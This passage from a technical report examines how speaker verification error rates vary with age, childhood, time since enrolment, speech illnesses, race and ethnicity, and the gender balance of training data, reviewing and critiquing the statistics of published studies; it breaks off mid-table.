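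Some of the irregularity probably comes from small samples. All six detection costs for the 17 oldest women are multiples of 1/61, so there were probably only 61 genuine trials. In that case, ECAPA-TDNN's EER of 6.6% for these women means it rejected four genuine trials, and ReDimNet's EER of 1.6% means it rejected one. Wrong labels may also contribute, for instance if two sisters recorded under one Common Voice ID.

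The smaller test used EARS, a set of high-quality recordings. Overall, all six models had slightly lower EERs for the 59 women than for the 43 men. The results by age for ECAPA-TDNN were:

| Age | Women | EER, women | Men | EER, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | 13 | 7.0% | 14 | 7.8% |
| 26–35 | 13 | 4.2% | 10 | 3.7% |
| 36–45 | 7 | 1.4% | 10 | 3.4% |
| 46–55 | 14 | 3.3% | 4 | 7.9% |
| 56–65 | 10 | 3.1% | 5 | 6.4% |
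| 66–75 | 2 | 3.7% | none | – |

The two oldest women form a single impostor pair, and the four men aged 46 to 55 form only six. The youngest adults are a somewhat larger group, and their error rates were high for both genders.

Baali and colleagues' summary does not match these tables. They write that men aged 18 to 25 did better than older men, but with ECAPA-TDNN these men had about twice the EER of men aged 26 to 45. They also write that people over 60 consistently did worse, but with all four speaker recognition models, men in their sixties had lower EERs than men in their teens and twenties. The significance tests behind the summary compare groups across five models, so, as the researchers acknowledge, they show whether a difference is consistent across those models, not whether it would hold in the wider population.

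Other studies do not show a clear disadvantage for older adults either. Kamel and colleagues split Common Voice speakers into three age bands. The EER, averaged over 12 models, was 11.1% for the youngest band, 13.4% for the middle band and 13.0% for the oldest. GSM mobile phone compression raised the EER by 2.4 percentage points for the middle band but only 1.3 for the oldest. For all ages together, the EER was 10.8%, lower than in any single band, perhaps because an impostor of a different age is easier to reject.

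In the Alzheimer's clinical trials covered by *Factors Affecting the Performance of Automated Speaker Verification*, the EER was 3.62% for participants aged 70 or under and 4.20% for those over 70. Each group had nearly 200 people, with similar average scores on a cognitive test. If one person's verification trials are correlated at 0.2, as assumed earlier, this gap could easily be due to chance.

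### Children

Age makes a much clearer difference among children. Zheng, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *An Age-Agnostic System for Robust Speaker Verification*, tested ECAPA-TDNN on the OGI collection, in which American children from kindergarten to grade 10 read words and sentences aloud. Each grade had 4,000 trials. The researchers tested a model trained on adult celebrities, the same model after further training on 866 children, and a system that combines the two. The EERs for some of the grades, and for adults on the small VoxCeleb1-O list, were:

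| System | Kindergarten | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Grade 10 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on adults | 30.65% | 23.90% | 12.55% | 6.15% | 0.80% |
| Further trained on children | 8.90% | 6.45% | 3.60% | 3.20% | 7.01% |
| Combined | 8.90% | 6.45% | 3.60% | 4.00% | 1.89% |

The adult-trained model's EER was five times as high for kindergartners as for 10th graders. All the children come from one collection, so differences in recording are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The comparison with adults is less reliable because the adults come from another collection, with different speech and different rules for choosing impostors.

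Further training on children's speech improved accuracy for every grade but raised the equal error rate (EER) for adults almost ninefold. After this training, the EER for kindergarten children was still nearly three times that for tenth-graders, even though the collection has about 100 children from each grade. A shortage of young children in the training data is therefore probably not the only reason their voices are hard to verify.

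The combined system keeps both models and adds a classifier that estimates whether a voice belongs to a child or an adult. If the probabilities are p꜀ and pₐ, and the two models produce the embeddings **E**꜀ and **E**ₐ, the new embedding places the two lists end to end:

**E** = [p꜀ · **E**꜀ ; pₐ · **E**ₐ]

When a voice is clearly a child's, the second half is close to zero and the result depends mainly on the child model, while for an adult it depends mainly on the adult model. But if the classifier labels one of a speaker's recordings as a child's and the other as an adult's, the similarity between them falls to about zero and the system rejects the speaker. This would mostly affect people whose voices are near the boundary, and tenth-graders did slightly worse with the combined system than with the child model. The classifier also misclassified 5% of the adult recordings, and the adult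 EER was about one percentage point higher than with the adult model.

All the children's recordings came from OGI and all the adults' from VoxCeleb, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell the two collections apart. If so, it would work less well in a home where parents and children use the same device.

*ChildAugment* (2024), a paper on altering adult speech to resemble children's, reports a much smaller disadvantage for children in earlier studies, where the EER rose by 40% to 45% when a model trained on adults had to verify children. In Zheng and colleagues' results, the EER for kindergarten children was 38 times the adult rate. That ratio partly reflects how accurate recent models have become on celebrity speech. It also varies with children's ages, and was only about eight for tenth-graders. Using a shared threshold creates a further problem. In *Inclusive Speaker Verification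 with Adaptive thresholding*, holding false accepts at 10% required a threshold of 0.52 for grades 1 to 5 but only 0.23 for grades 8 to 10.

Speakers are harder to verify in real classrooms than in quiet recordings. Tabatabaee, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded mathematics lessons in grades 6 to 8 for *Speaker Verification Under Real Classroom Conditions for English Speech*. Teachers and pupils enrolled by reading a short passage, and the systems then compared those profiles with speech from the lessons. A standard ECAPA-TDNN trained mostly on adults had an average EER of 20.26%. Training it further on classroom recordings reduced this to 16.44%, and a new model built on WavLM reached 15.40%.

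These error rates are for teachers and pupils combined. Noise also contributed to the errors. Across five sets of test classrooms, the new model's EER ranged from 11.84% in a set with little group discussion to 18.41% in one with a lot. By comparison, the adult-trained model in Zheng and colleagues' test had EERs of 6% to 13% for children in the same grades reading aloud.

### Years after enrolment

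Measuring how aging affects accuracy requires recordings of the same speakers over many years. Ai, Bao and colleagues (2025) collected such recordings from YouTube and the Chinese video site Bilibili for *VoxAging*. The dataset has 226 English speakers and 67 Mandarin speakers, recorded weekly over periods of up to 17 years. The team tested seven speaker recognition models on pairs of recordings separated by different numbers of years.

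For English speakers, the EER of ERes2Net-large, the model with the best score on VoxCeleb1-O, rose from 2.89% with no gap to 3.87% with a gap of ten years. The EERs of the other six models rose by between 0.87 and 2.98 points. For Mandarin speakers, ERes2Net-large's EER rose from 10.52% with no gap to 13.72% with a gap of four years. Ai and colleagues also tested a face recognition model on the English speakers' videos and found it more robust to ageing, with an EER that rose from 0.31% to 1.52%. The face model was much more accurate throughout, but its error rate grew almost fivefold over the ten years, while the voice model's grew by a third.

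ERes2Net-large gave these results for different groups of English speakers:

| Group | Speakers | EER, no gap | EER, ten-year gap | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 92 | 4.12% | 5.24% | 1.12 points |
| 30 to 40 | 77 | 3.43% | 4.93% | 1.50 points |
| 40 to 50 | 31 | 2.57% | 4.24% | 1.67 points |
| 50 to 60 | 16 | 2.58% | 3.75% | 1.17 points |
| Over 60 | 10 | 2.82% | 3.12% | 0.30 points |
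| Men | 114 | 3.54% | 4.09% | 0.55 points |
| Women | 112 | 4.15% | 6.77% | 2.62 points |

On the first question about age, the youngest adults had the highest EER when there was no gap, as in EARS. On the second, the last column shows that EER rose most for people in their forties and least for those over 60. That conflicts with a 2011 study by Kelly and Harte, summarised in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Automated Speaker Verification*, which followed 13 adults for 30 to 40 years and found that their scores fell faster from the age of 60. Neither study is large enough to settle the matter, since one had only ten people over 60 and the other had 13 people of all ages. The ages in VoxAging are also model estimates, because the researchers knew the dates of the videos but not the speakers' ages.

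The difference between men and women involves far more people. Women's EER rose almost five times as much as men's, so the gap grew from 0.6 points with no time between recordings to 2.7 points after ten years. An audit that uses only recordings made close together would miss most of this gap.

Ageing may not explain all of these increases. People who post videos for ten years probably change their microphones and rooms. The ten-year figure also includes only people with at least ten years of recordings, so its speakers may differ from those in the figures for shorter gaps. The cleaning process could instead make the effect of ageing look smaller, as with the TidyVoice data. Ai and colleagues updated their reference recordings over time to allow for ageing, but their filter may still have removed clips in which a person's voice had changed a lot.

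### Ageing in English and Finnish

*Speaker Verification Across Ages* (Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen, 2023) studied ageing in English and Finnish with ECAPA-TDNN. The English data were VoxCeleb1 recordings of 371 men and 299 women from the United States, with estimated ages. The Finnish data were interviews with Helsinki residents, recorded about 20 years apart between 1970 and 2013.

| Gap between recordings | EER, men | EER, women |
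|---|---|---|
| English, none (different sessions) | 1.60% | 1.59% |
| English, 1 year | 2.30% | 2.29% |
| English, 10 years | 3.49% | 3.89% |
| Finnish, none | 5.12% | 10.04% |
| Finnish, 20 years | 18.68% | 21.67% |
| Finnish, 40 years | 51.61% | 40.61% |

In English, about a third of the ten-year increase appeared after one year. Adult voices are unlikely to age that much in a year, so other differences between recordings probably contribute too. Kamel and colleagues' results also suggest that short gaps have little effect. Their models had an average EER of 16.8% on VoxCeleb1 pairs with a nominal gap of zero, 17.7% after one year and 17.6% after five.

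After 40 years, the Finnish error rates are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so a voice profile that old was almost useless in this test. The rates come from only 13 speakers. The pairs of recordings with no time gap came from a single interview, with the same microphone and room, so the increase also includes the effect of changing all the recording conditions, presumably including the equipment.

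Singh and colleagues also estimated how fast scores fall with a model of the form

score = μ + β · (years between recordings) + γ

where μ is the average score with no gap, β is the change per year and γ allows for other differences between sessions. In English, genuine scores fell by 0.36 a year for women and 0.13 for men, on a scale where genuine trials with no gap averaged about 9.5 and impostor trials about −1.9. In Finnish, they fell faster for men, at 0.25 a year against 0.18 for women. So the finding that ageing affects women more, which VoxAging shares, may be specific to the English recordings. Both English datasets come from online video, and the Finnish one has few speakers, so the language itself may not be the reason.

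Impostor scores hardly changed with age in either language, so ageing mainly causes false rejects, and the EER understates them. Suppose genuine scores start five standard deviations above impostor scores, which gives an EER of 0.6%. If ageing lowers the genuine scores by half a standard deviation, the EER rises only to 1.2%, because calculating it again lowers the threshold. A bank that kept its old threshold would see its false reject rate rise from 0.6% to 2.3%, while its false accept rate stayed the same.

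Enrolling customers again would restore the match. A system could also update the profile after each successful call. For example, a pension insurer that phones people every six months could do this. But if the system accepted an impostor, it would add the impostor's voice to the profile.

Children's voices change much faster than adults'. In *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification*, Shetty, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used yearly recordings of four boys and four girls from grade 1 to grade 4. An ECAPA-TDNN trained on children's speech had EERs of 15.5% to 22.5% when both recordings were from the same grade, and 23.4% to 40.3% when they were from different grades. The average EER was about 31% for a gap of one year, 37% for two and 35% for three.

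Part of that increase may come from how the researchers built the trials. Genuine pairs combined recordings from different years, while impostor pairs came from the same year and so may have shared a microphone or room. That makes recordings of the same child seem less alike and recordings of different children seem more alike. The exact figures are also uncertain because there were only eight children. The team's best system, which added synthetic copies of the training speech and a layer designed to blur age-related detail, still averaged about 25% after one year and 33% after three. A family device that stores a six-year-old's voice would probably need a new recording at least every year.

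### Illnesses that change speech

The study of Alzheimer's trials aimed to detect people who join a trial twice, which can distort the results. Its 659 participants described pictures and listed words every 12 weeks for 48 weeks. The researchers grouped the recordings by the severity of dementia at the time and tested TitaNet on each group. The EER was about 1 to 1.5 percentage points higher for participants with severe dementia than for healthy participants. The difference remained when the researchers cut every group to 25 people, the number of healthy participants. TitaNet also scored recordings of different people as more similar when the speakers had moderate or severe dementia than when they were healthy, which would lead to false accepts.

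At least part of this increase may come from clinicians' voices in the recordings rather than from dementia itself. The EER was 3.38% when clinicians talked during a task and 2.90% when they did not. Participants whose recordings included clinician speech also had lower cognitive scores, averaging 14.8 out of 30 compared with 17.7 for the others. People with severe dementia probably need more prompting, and the same clinician's voice in several patients' recordings would make those patients sound more alike. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Automated Speaker Verification* reports the effects of dementia and clinician speech separately, so it is unclear how much of the increase would remain in recordings without a clinician's voice.

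Parkinson's disease often causes dysarthria, a difficulty in controlling the muscles used for speech. A 2021 study by Si and colleagues used recordings of 300 people from a Parkinson's phone study, but compared them by race and gender. The closest evidence therefore comes from research on dysarthria in general. Tayebi Arasteh, Weise and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification*, had recordings of more than 3,800 people, including patients with several speech and voice disorders. For each comparison they trained and tested a separate model on equal numbers of people from each group, and repeated this 20 times with different people:

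| Group | Headset | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Adults without a disorder | Plantronics | 3.12% |
| Adults with dysarthria | Plantronics | 2.91% |
| Adults with speech affected by jaw or face surgery | dnt | 3.05% |
| Adults with a voice disorder (dysphonia) | Logitech | 2.40% |
| Children without a disorder | Plantronics | 5.72% |
| Children with cleft lip and palate | Plantronics | 7.82% |
| Children with cleft lip and palate | dnt | 5.25% |

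Adults with dysarthria had about the same error rate as the healthy group, and those with dysphonia had a lower one. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, whose main concern was privacy, regard the low error rate as a risk because it makes patients easier to identify from supposedly anonymous recordings. But the adult groups were not well matched, because the healthy adults averaged 24 years old and the patients about 61, and the dysphonia group used a different headset.

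Children with cleft lip and palate did worse than healthy children on the same headset, but slightly better on another. The 2.6-point difference between the two headsets was larger than the difference between children with and without the condition.

Kamel and colleagues also found little effect of dysarthria. On TORGO, a collection of dysarthric speech, their 12 models had average EERs of 30.2% to 32.7% for speakers with dysarthria, depending on its severity, and 31.8% for speakers without it. Error rates this high for healthy speakers suggest that the recordings were difficult for other reasons, which could hide an effect of the condition.

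All these studies compare patients with other people, so they do not show what happens to a customer who enrols while healthy and then falls ill. Halpern, Tienkamp and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the effect of speech pathology on automatic and human speaker verification*, came closer to testing this by recording Dutch patients before and after surgery for mouth cancer. In one group of six, most of whom had advanced tongue tumours, ECAPA-TDNN had an EER of 1.00% on recordings made before surgery. The EER rose to 6.35% when the researchers added recordings from the month after surgery. It was 3.50% when they instead added recordings from about six months after, perhaps because the patients' speech had partly recovered. Patients whose speech was harder to understand, according to an automatic measure, tended to have higher error rates.

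The recordings before and after surgery also came from different sessions, which could raise the error rate by itself. But in a second group of six with early-stage tumours, the EER rose only from 0% to 0.13% after six months. That suggests the change in speech was important in the first group, although the second group's recordings came from a quieter room.

Halpern and colleagues' results are compatible with the finding that accuracy differs little between people with and without dysarthria. An illness can leave patients' voices as easy to tell apart as anyone else's but make each patient sound less like the profile they stored when healthy. For a customer with Parkinson's disease, recordings from before and after the speech symptoms began are therefore more informative than comparisons with healthy people.

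## Do error rates differ by race or ethnicity?

Researchers have compared speaker recognition by race or ethnicity far less often than by gender or nationality. In a 2024 list of studies of bias in speaker recognition, Hutiri and colleagues cited five on gender, three on nationality and one on race. The most detailed comparison, from 2022, used recordings of people saying "aaah". It found lower accuracy for Latinx speakers than for White speakers in at least five of six systems, but several features of the test make that result hard to apply to ordinary speech.

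### Why there is so little evidence

The datasets that researchers use most do not record race. *Benchmark Dataset Dynamics, Bias and Privacy Challenges in Voice Biometrics Research* (Rusti, Pnacek(ova) and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 671 speaker recognition papers from ten years of Interspeech, a leading speech conference. VoxCeleb1 accounted for more than half of all test data use in 2020 and 2021, and its only labels are gender and nationality. A later version of the study, *Data Perspective on Ethical Challenges in Voice Biometrics Research* (Leschanowsky and colleagues, 2025), examined the older telephone datasets. One of these, Switchboard, records each speaker's age, gender, education and place of birth, but not race.

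Mixer, which supplied many of the recordings for NIST's evaluations, includes ethnicity, but researchers have to pay for access and many of the fields describing speakers are empty. Rusti and colleagues could not establish how the collectors chose the ethnic categories. They also note that EU data protection law treats ethnic origin as especially sensitive and restricts its use, which gives collectors a reason not to ask about it.

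Newer work has not filled the gap. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) checked 100 speech datasets for properties including gender, age, accent and dialect, but not race. Kamel and colleagues kept only gender and age as demographic comparisons in their 2026 benchmark, and they describe its subgroup information as incomplete.

Even with better labels, race would be difficult to study because it is not a property of sound. Like nationality, it can affect a system's scores only through things that vary with it, such as dialect or the phones people own. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021) grouped speakers by skin tone, though it acknowledges that a visual trait is a poor way to study speech. It still found differences in speech-to-text errors between skin tones.

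There is much more evidence on speech-to-text systems than on speaker recognition. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024) introduced Fair-Speech, a dataset of recordings from 593 people in the United States who stated their own ethnicity. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports that all nine models tested on this dataset made the most errors for Black speakers. The most accurate model had a word error rate of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for White speakers. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) links such gaps to vowel differences between dialects, although its recordings include only five African American speakers. These results may not hold for speaker recognition, because dialect may affect it differently.

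*FaiST* (Jahan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a new collection of podcasts and interviews in which speakers identify themselves as African American or Asian American, which might eventually help answer this question. The paper reports racial bias in 18 speech-to-text systems but no speaker verification results. Its White speakers come from VoxCeleb, which would complicate a verification test because the groups' recordings may differ in quality and many models were trained on VoxCeleb.

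### An identification test with 300 speakers

Ordinary speech mixes a person's voice, accent and words in the same signal, as *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* points out. For *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) used recordings without words to reduce the influence of accent and language. The recordings came from mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease in which participants said "aaah" at a steady volume for up to ten seconds. The researchers removed noisy or very short clips and set the rest to the same average loudness.

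The researchers assembled two matched sets of 300 people. The set for race had 75 White, 75 Black, 75 Latinx and 75 Asian speakers, with 13 women, 62 men and 512 clips in each group. The set for gender had 150 women and 150 men, with the same racial mix and 1,444 clips for each gender.

The task was closed-set identification, so the right person was always among the candidates. Chen and colleagues trained five research models from scratch on clips from the 300 people, then tested them on other clips from the same people. They did this five times with different test clips and averaged the results. The sixth system was Microsoft Azure's commercial speaker recognition service, as it stood in March 2021. It could handle only 24 speakers in this test, so the researchers chose 24 at random from each matched set, presumably six from each racial group.

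They published accuracy figures by race for three of the systems:

| System | White | Black | Latinx | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 77.58% | 65.83% | 69.67% | 61.22% |
| ResNet-34 | 97.33% | 90.67% | 88.00% | 94.67% |
| AutoSpeech | 97.33% | 90.67% | 85.33% | 88.00% |

White speakers had the highest accuracy in all three systems. Azure was least accurate for Asian speakers, and the two research models were least accurate for Latinx speakers. In statistical tests, the researchers found significantly lower accuracy for Latinx speakers than for White speakers in AutoSpeech and two other research models, 1d-CNN and ResNet-18. They found no significant racial differences in ResNet-34 or in TDNN, the fifth research model. In Azure, accuracy was significantly higher for White speakers than for Black and Asian speakers.

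The results for gender depended on the type of system. All five research models were more accurate for women, three of them significantly so. The gap was 3.67 percentage points in AutoSpeech (89.00% for women and 85.34% for men) and 1.33 points in ResNet-34. Azure, the only commercial product, was more accurate for men (73.33%) than for women (58.33%). The study's abstract mentions only the advantage for women, although Azure's gap was four times as large as AutoSpeech's.

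### Where Chen and colleagues located the cause

The researchers considered two explanations. The voices in one group might differ in ways that make its speakers harder to identify, or the neural networks might learn features that work less well for that group. To choose between these, they measured properties of the recordings such as loudness, pitch and formants (the frequencies that the throat and mouth amplify).

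In Chen and colleagues' table, 11 of the 14 measures differed significantly between women and men. Only five differed significantly between racial groups, and those differences were small. The researchers therefore attribute the gender gap to both the voices and the learned features, and the racial gap mainly to the learned features. A shortage of Latinx speakers in training can't explain the gaps in the research models, because all four groups contributed equally to the training data. The researchers attribute Azure's racial gap to unbalanced training data, but they had no access to that data.

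Chen and colleagues also found that the parts of the sound three of the research models relied on most were mostly related to formants. The first formant was slightly lower for Latinx speakers than for White speakers, averaging 485 Hz against 495 Hz, and they argue that this made that formant harder for the models to find. For gender, they argue that the networks handle men's formants less well because these lie at low frequencies, where the patterns are more irregular.

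Their own measurements do not support either argument. The 10 Hz difference between Latinx and White speakers is tiny compared with the standard deviation within each group, about 160 Hz. Asian speakers had an even lower first formant, 454 Hz, yet both ResNet-34 and AutoSpeech identified them more accurately than Latinx speakers. In the gender table, men have a higher first formant than women, 522 Hz against 361 Hz, the opposite of what the explanation requires and of what the researchers say about men's voices. The formant measurements may be unreliable. The equal training data rules out one cause of the racial gap in the research models, but the study does not establish the actual cause.

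### How far the results can be trusted

The abstract reports that accuracy for Latinx speakers "can be 12% lower than Whites", with a 95% confidence interval of 1.58% to 14.15%. These are percentage points. The 12-point gap comes from AutoSpeech, but the interval comes from 1d-CNN. AutoSpeech's own interval is given as 1.95 to 7.66, which does not contain 12. The abstract's interval for the 3.67-point gender gap, 1.23% to 11.57%, does come from AutoSpeech, but it is centred on 6.4 instead of 3.67. Azure's intervals are centred correctly, so the problem seems to affect only some of the models.

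The statistical tests also don't show whether the gap would appear with other Latinx and White speakers. Each group has only five accuracy values per system, one for each round of testing, and all five come from the same 75 people. A small p-value therefore means only that the gap persisted when the researchers changed the test clips.

Counting each speaker as one observation gives a better, though still rough, estimate of the uncertainty. AutoSpeech's accuracies are equivalent to identifying 73 of 75 White speakers and 64 of 75 Latinx speakers, a 12-point gap with a margin of error of about nine points either way. That would be reasonable evidence of a difference if it were the only comparison, but six pairs of racial groups and six systems give 36 chances to find a large gap. Azure was tested on six people in each group, so one person whom the system never recognised would lower a group's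 accuracy by nearly 17 points, more than the gap between White and Asian speakers.

The groups also differed in age, with White speakers averaging 32 years old and Latinx speakers 27. In both EARS and VoxAging, the youngest adults had relatively high error rates, so age could account for part of the gap. Participants recorded themselves on their own phones, so the models may have partly recognised the phone or the room. If one group's phones were harder to tell apart, its accuracy would be lower for reasons unrelated to voices. Because 83% of the speakers in the race set were men, the results give little information about women of any race.

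Leaving out words was a sensible way to isolate the voice, but it also removed dialect and accent, which are perhaps the most likely ways for race to affect a system in practice. The task also didn't involve a threshold. Estevez and Ferrer found that an accent mainly shifted scores relative to a fixed threshold, and a closed-set test can't detect that problem because the system only has to pick the best match. Azure's accuracy of 61% to 78% among just 24 people suggests that it was working far from the conditions it was built for. The study is some evidence that gaps can appear without differences in wording, but a bank can't use it to estimate how often its system would reject Latinx or Black customers.

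### Ethnicity in SVeritas

Baali and colleagues provide a comparison with actual speech in SVeritas, their 2025 benchmark, using the high-quality EARS recordings. They paired speakers only with people of the same gender and ethnicity. These are the equal error rates (EERs) for ECAPA-TDNN:

| Ethnicity | Women | EER, women | Men | EER, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40 | 3.90% | 31 | 4.87% |
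| Black | 13 | 5.18% | 5 | 3.10% |
| Hispanic | 4 | 2.02% | 5 | 5.97% |
| Asian | 2 | 6.59% | 2 | 0.30% |

Whether each other group had a higher or lower EER than White speakers depended on gender. Black women had a higher EER than White women in all six models, while Black men had a lower EER than White men in five of the six. Hispanic women had a lower EER than White women in all six models, but Hispanic men had a higher EER than White men in five. The result for Hispanic men is in the same direction as Chen and colleagues' finding for a mostly male Latinx group, but it is based on five men.

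Baali and colleagues write that Asian men performed worse, but in their table the two Asian men have a lower EER than White men in every model. Two men form only one impostor pair, so the result depends on whether they sound alike.

The comparison between Black and White women involves the most people. As with the age groups, its p-value of 0.001 shows only that the difference is consistent across five models. With 13 Black women, and the same assumed correlation of 0.2 between one person's trials, the 1.3-point gap in ECAPA-TDNN has a standard error of about three points. A different sample of Black women could easily have had a lower EER than the White women.

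### How a search magnifies a small gap

Identification can turn a difference that is barely visible in verification into a large one. Suppose a system confuses a speaker with any one other person with probability e. If the comparisons are independent, it names the right person from a list of N with probability

(1 − e)^(N − 1)

With 300 people on the list, AutoSpeech's accuracy of 97.33% for White speakers corresponds to an e of about 0.009%, and its accuracy of 85.33% for Latinx speakers corresponds to an e of about 0.053%. A difference of 0.04 percentage points in each comparison is therefore enough to produce the 12-point gap in accuracy. With only 24 people on the list, the same values of e would give accuracies of 99.8% and 98.8%.

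The same thing happens when the speaker is not on the list. If the false accept rate is f, an outsider's chance of at least one false match in a search of N voices is

1 − (1 − f)^N

The false accept rates of 0.1% overall and about 0.5% for Indian men in Hutiri and colleagues' 2024 test would have these effects in a search:

| Voices searched | False accept rate of 0.1% | False accept rate of 0.5% | Gap |
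|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 points |
| 20 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 7.6 points |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 45 points |
| 2,000 | 86% | over 99.9% | 14 points |

In a search of 200 voices, the person with the higher false accept rate is more likely than not to match someone by mistake. The ratio between the two people's risks is 3.5, down from 5 for a single comparison, but the difference is 45 percentage points, up from 0.4. The difference is largest in a search of about 400 voices. It shrinks in much larger searches because almost everyone gets a false match.

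These figures assume that the higher rate applies to every voice on the list. But tests such as SVeritas measure false accepts between people of the same group, and impostors from other groups are usually easier to reject. Suppose someone who is not in a police collection of 200 voices has a 0.5% chance of falsely matching each voice from their own group and a 0.01% chance of matching each of the others. The chance of at least one false match is 23% if 50 of the voices belong to that person's group, and 53% if 150 do.

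## Does unbalanced training data explain the gaps?

The usual explanation for these gaps is that a network works best for the groups most common in its training data. The organisers of the 2013 mobile evaluation gave this explanation for women's higher error rates. Training lowers the average error over all the speakers in the data. If 10% of them are women, cutting the men's average error by one point lowers the overall average as much as cutting the women's by nine.

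Speaker recognition networks learn by comparing people with one another, so an imbalance in the number of speakers becomes a larger imbalance in the comparisons. If 90% of the speakers are men and the training program draws pairs at random, 81% of the pairs are two men and only 1% are two women, which are the pairs the network needs to learn to tell women apart.

Researchers can test whether unbalanced training data explains the gaps. If it does, a group with a larger share of the training data should have a lower error rate, reversing the shares should reverse the gap, and equal shares should remove it.

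### Who is in the training data

Most of the models in the audits were trained on VoxCeleb2. *VoxCeleb2* (Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman, 2018) describes the dataset as "fairly gender balanced", with 3,761 men among 6,112 speakers, or 61%. At that ratio, a random pair of speakers is about 2.4 times as likely to be two men as two women. The speakers come from 145 nationalities, and 29% are US nationals. Another 428 are of unknown nationality, and the other 144 nationalities average roughly 27 speakers each.

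The automated collection process affected which speakers were included. The team started with more than 9,000 names from a face recognition dataset, searched YouTube for each name plus the word "interview", and downloaded the top 100 videos. As with VoxCeleb1, software kept only the clips that passed its face and lip checks. *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* attributes the predominance of English in the VoxCeleb datasets to the design of this process. The English search word may have contributed. A Norwegian actor in the data may be speaking English, so the number of nationalities overstates the variety of languages.

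The face check discards many good clips. *VoxCeleb* (2017), which introduced the first dataset, reports figures for its stricter version of the process. On standard test sets, the face recognition step made no false matches but found only 72.6% of the true ones, and the lip-matching step found 61.3%. If the two steps fail independently, only about 45% of usable clips pass both. A group whose faces the software recognises less reliably would lose more clips, but the overall figures don't show whether that happened.

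Other training collections have different imbalances. Rusti and colleagues note that the Switchboard telephone calls come mostly from college students, and that women are over-represented in Mixer, the source of many NIST recordings. Yet a system tested on NIST's 2010 calls still had a higher equal error rate (EER) for women. Jin and colleagues trained a model on VoxCeleb2, which has a male majority, and its EER for men was twice that for women. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that under-representation explains the gaps. Rarity also didn't predict which accents did badly in Estevez and Ferrer's test, where German and Canadian speakers did well. But these comparisons differ in much besides the training data, so they can't settle the question. A better test is to change only the mix of speakers.

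### Reversing the majority

Shen, Yang and colleagues ran this experiment at Amazon in *Improving fairness in speaker verification via Group-adapted Fusion Network* (2022). They drew five training sets of 2,500 people each from VoxCeleb2, with ratios of women to men of 9:1, 4:1, 1:1, 1:4 and 1:9. They trained two sizes of a 34-layer network on each set and tested them on VoxCeleb1. The test had 150,000 genuine trials for each gender, and half of the impostor trials for each gender paired a woman with a man.

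When the training data was unbalanced, the EER was higher for the gender with less data. In the smaller network trained on nine women for every man, it was 3.52% for women and 7.22% for men. With nine men for every woman the gap reversed, and the published improvements over this network imply a gap of about 2.9 percentage points. With equal numbers, the gap was less than 0.35 points in both this network and one four times the size. The overall EER also rose as the mix became more unequal, even though the total amount of data stayed about the same. The larger network reduced the error rates by only about 5%.

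This is the strongest evidence that the composition of training data can cause a gender gap. But a ratio of nine to one is far more unbalanced than VoxCeleb2's actual ratio of about three men to two women. These results suggest that a model trained on all of VoxCeleb2 should do slightly better for men. Jin and colleagues used the same type of network but found a gap of 0.70 points in women's favour, at a much lower overall error rate. The imbalance can't explain a gap in the opposite direction, so something else in the training or the test must have outweighed it.

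The experiment also changed both the share and the number of men. Moving from 9:1 to 1:1 raised their share from 10% to 50% and their number from 250 to 1,250, so the improved performance for men could come from either change.

### Balancing gender and age

A group at the University of Cagliari and its collaborators studied balancing in a series of papers, using speech from Common Voice volunteers. In the earliest, *Exploring Algorithmic Fairness in Deep Speaker Verification* (2020), Fenu, Lafhouli and Marras trained a separate network for each of four languages. Each training set had equal numbers of women and men within every age band. The test set for each language had ten women and ten men under 40, and ten women and ten men aged 40 or older.

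Gaps remained, and their direction depended on the language:

| Language of the model | Largest reported gender gap in EER | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.25 points | Women, compared with men under 40 |
| Spanish | 3.75 points | Men, among people under 40 |
| French | 3.75 points | Men, among people under 40 |
| German | About 2.75 points | Men, at the same age |

Among older Spanish speakers there was almost no gap, with EERs of 7.37% and 7.38%. At a shared threshold, the English model produced more false accepts for women and people over 40, and more false rejects for men and younger people.

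Fenu and colleagues conclude that the models treat groups differently despite balanced training data, but their test is too small to support that firmly. Each group had 400 genuine trials from only ten people. If the correlation between one person's trials is 0.2, as assumed earlier, those 400 trials provide only as much information as about 45 independent ones. A false reject rate of 7% would then have a margin of error of about seven points either way. Individual speakers clearly affected the results. About half of the women in the English test accounted for most of the women's errors, and one man who had recorded himself in very difficult conditions accounted for 26 errors.

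The training sets were also balanced by gender but not by age. Each age band had equal numbers of women and men, but one band could be much larger than another. In a later version of the English data, about three quarters of the training speakers were under 40. If the same was true in 2020, this study contradicts the simple prediction that the majority does best, because older people tended to have lower error rates.

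*Improving Fairness in Speaker Recognition* (2021) directly compared training on balanced and unbalanced data. It introduced FairVoice, a selection of Common Voice recordings labelled by language, gender and age. The speakers were divided into eight groups by language (English or Spanish), gender, and age, split at 40. The researchers trained Thin-ResNet and x-vector networks and found that models trained on balanced data were fairer across the groups and still accurate.

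Fenu, Marras and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Voice Biometrics*, returned to the English speakers with three networks and more measures of fairness. These were the two training sets:

| Group | Unbalanced set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 40 | 718 | 155 |
| Women 40 and over | 400 | 155 |
| Men under 40 | 3,935 | 155 |
| Men 40 and over | 1,093 | 155 |
| Total | 6,146 | 620 |

The test used 100 other people, 25 from each group. To measure gender gaps, the researchers paired people only with impostors of the same gender, and to measure age gaps, only with impostors of the same age group. The overall error rates before and after balancing were:

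| Network | Impostors share | EER, unbalanced | EER, balanced | False rejects at 1% false accepts, unbalanced | False rejects at 1% false accepts, balanced |
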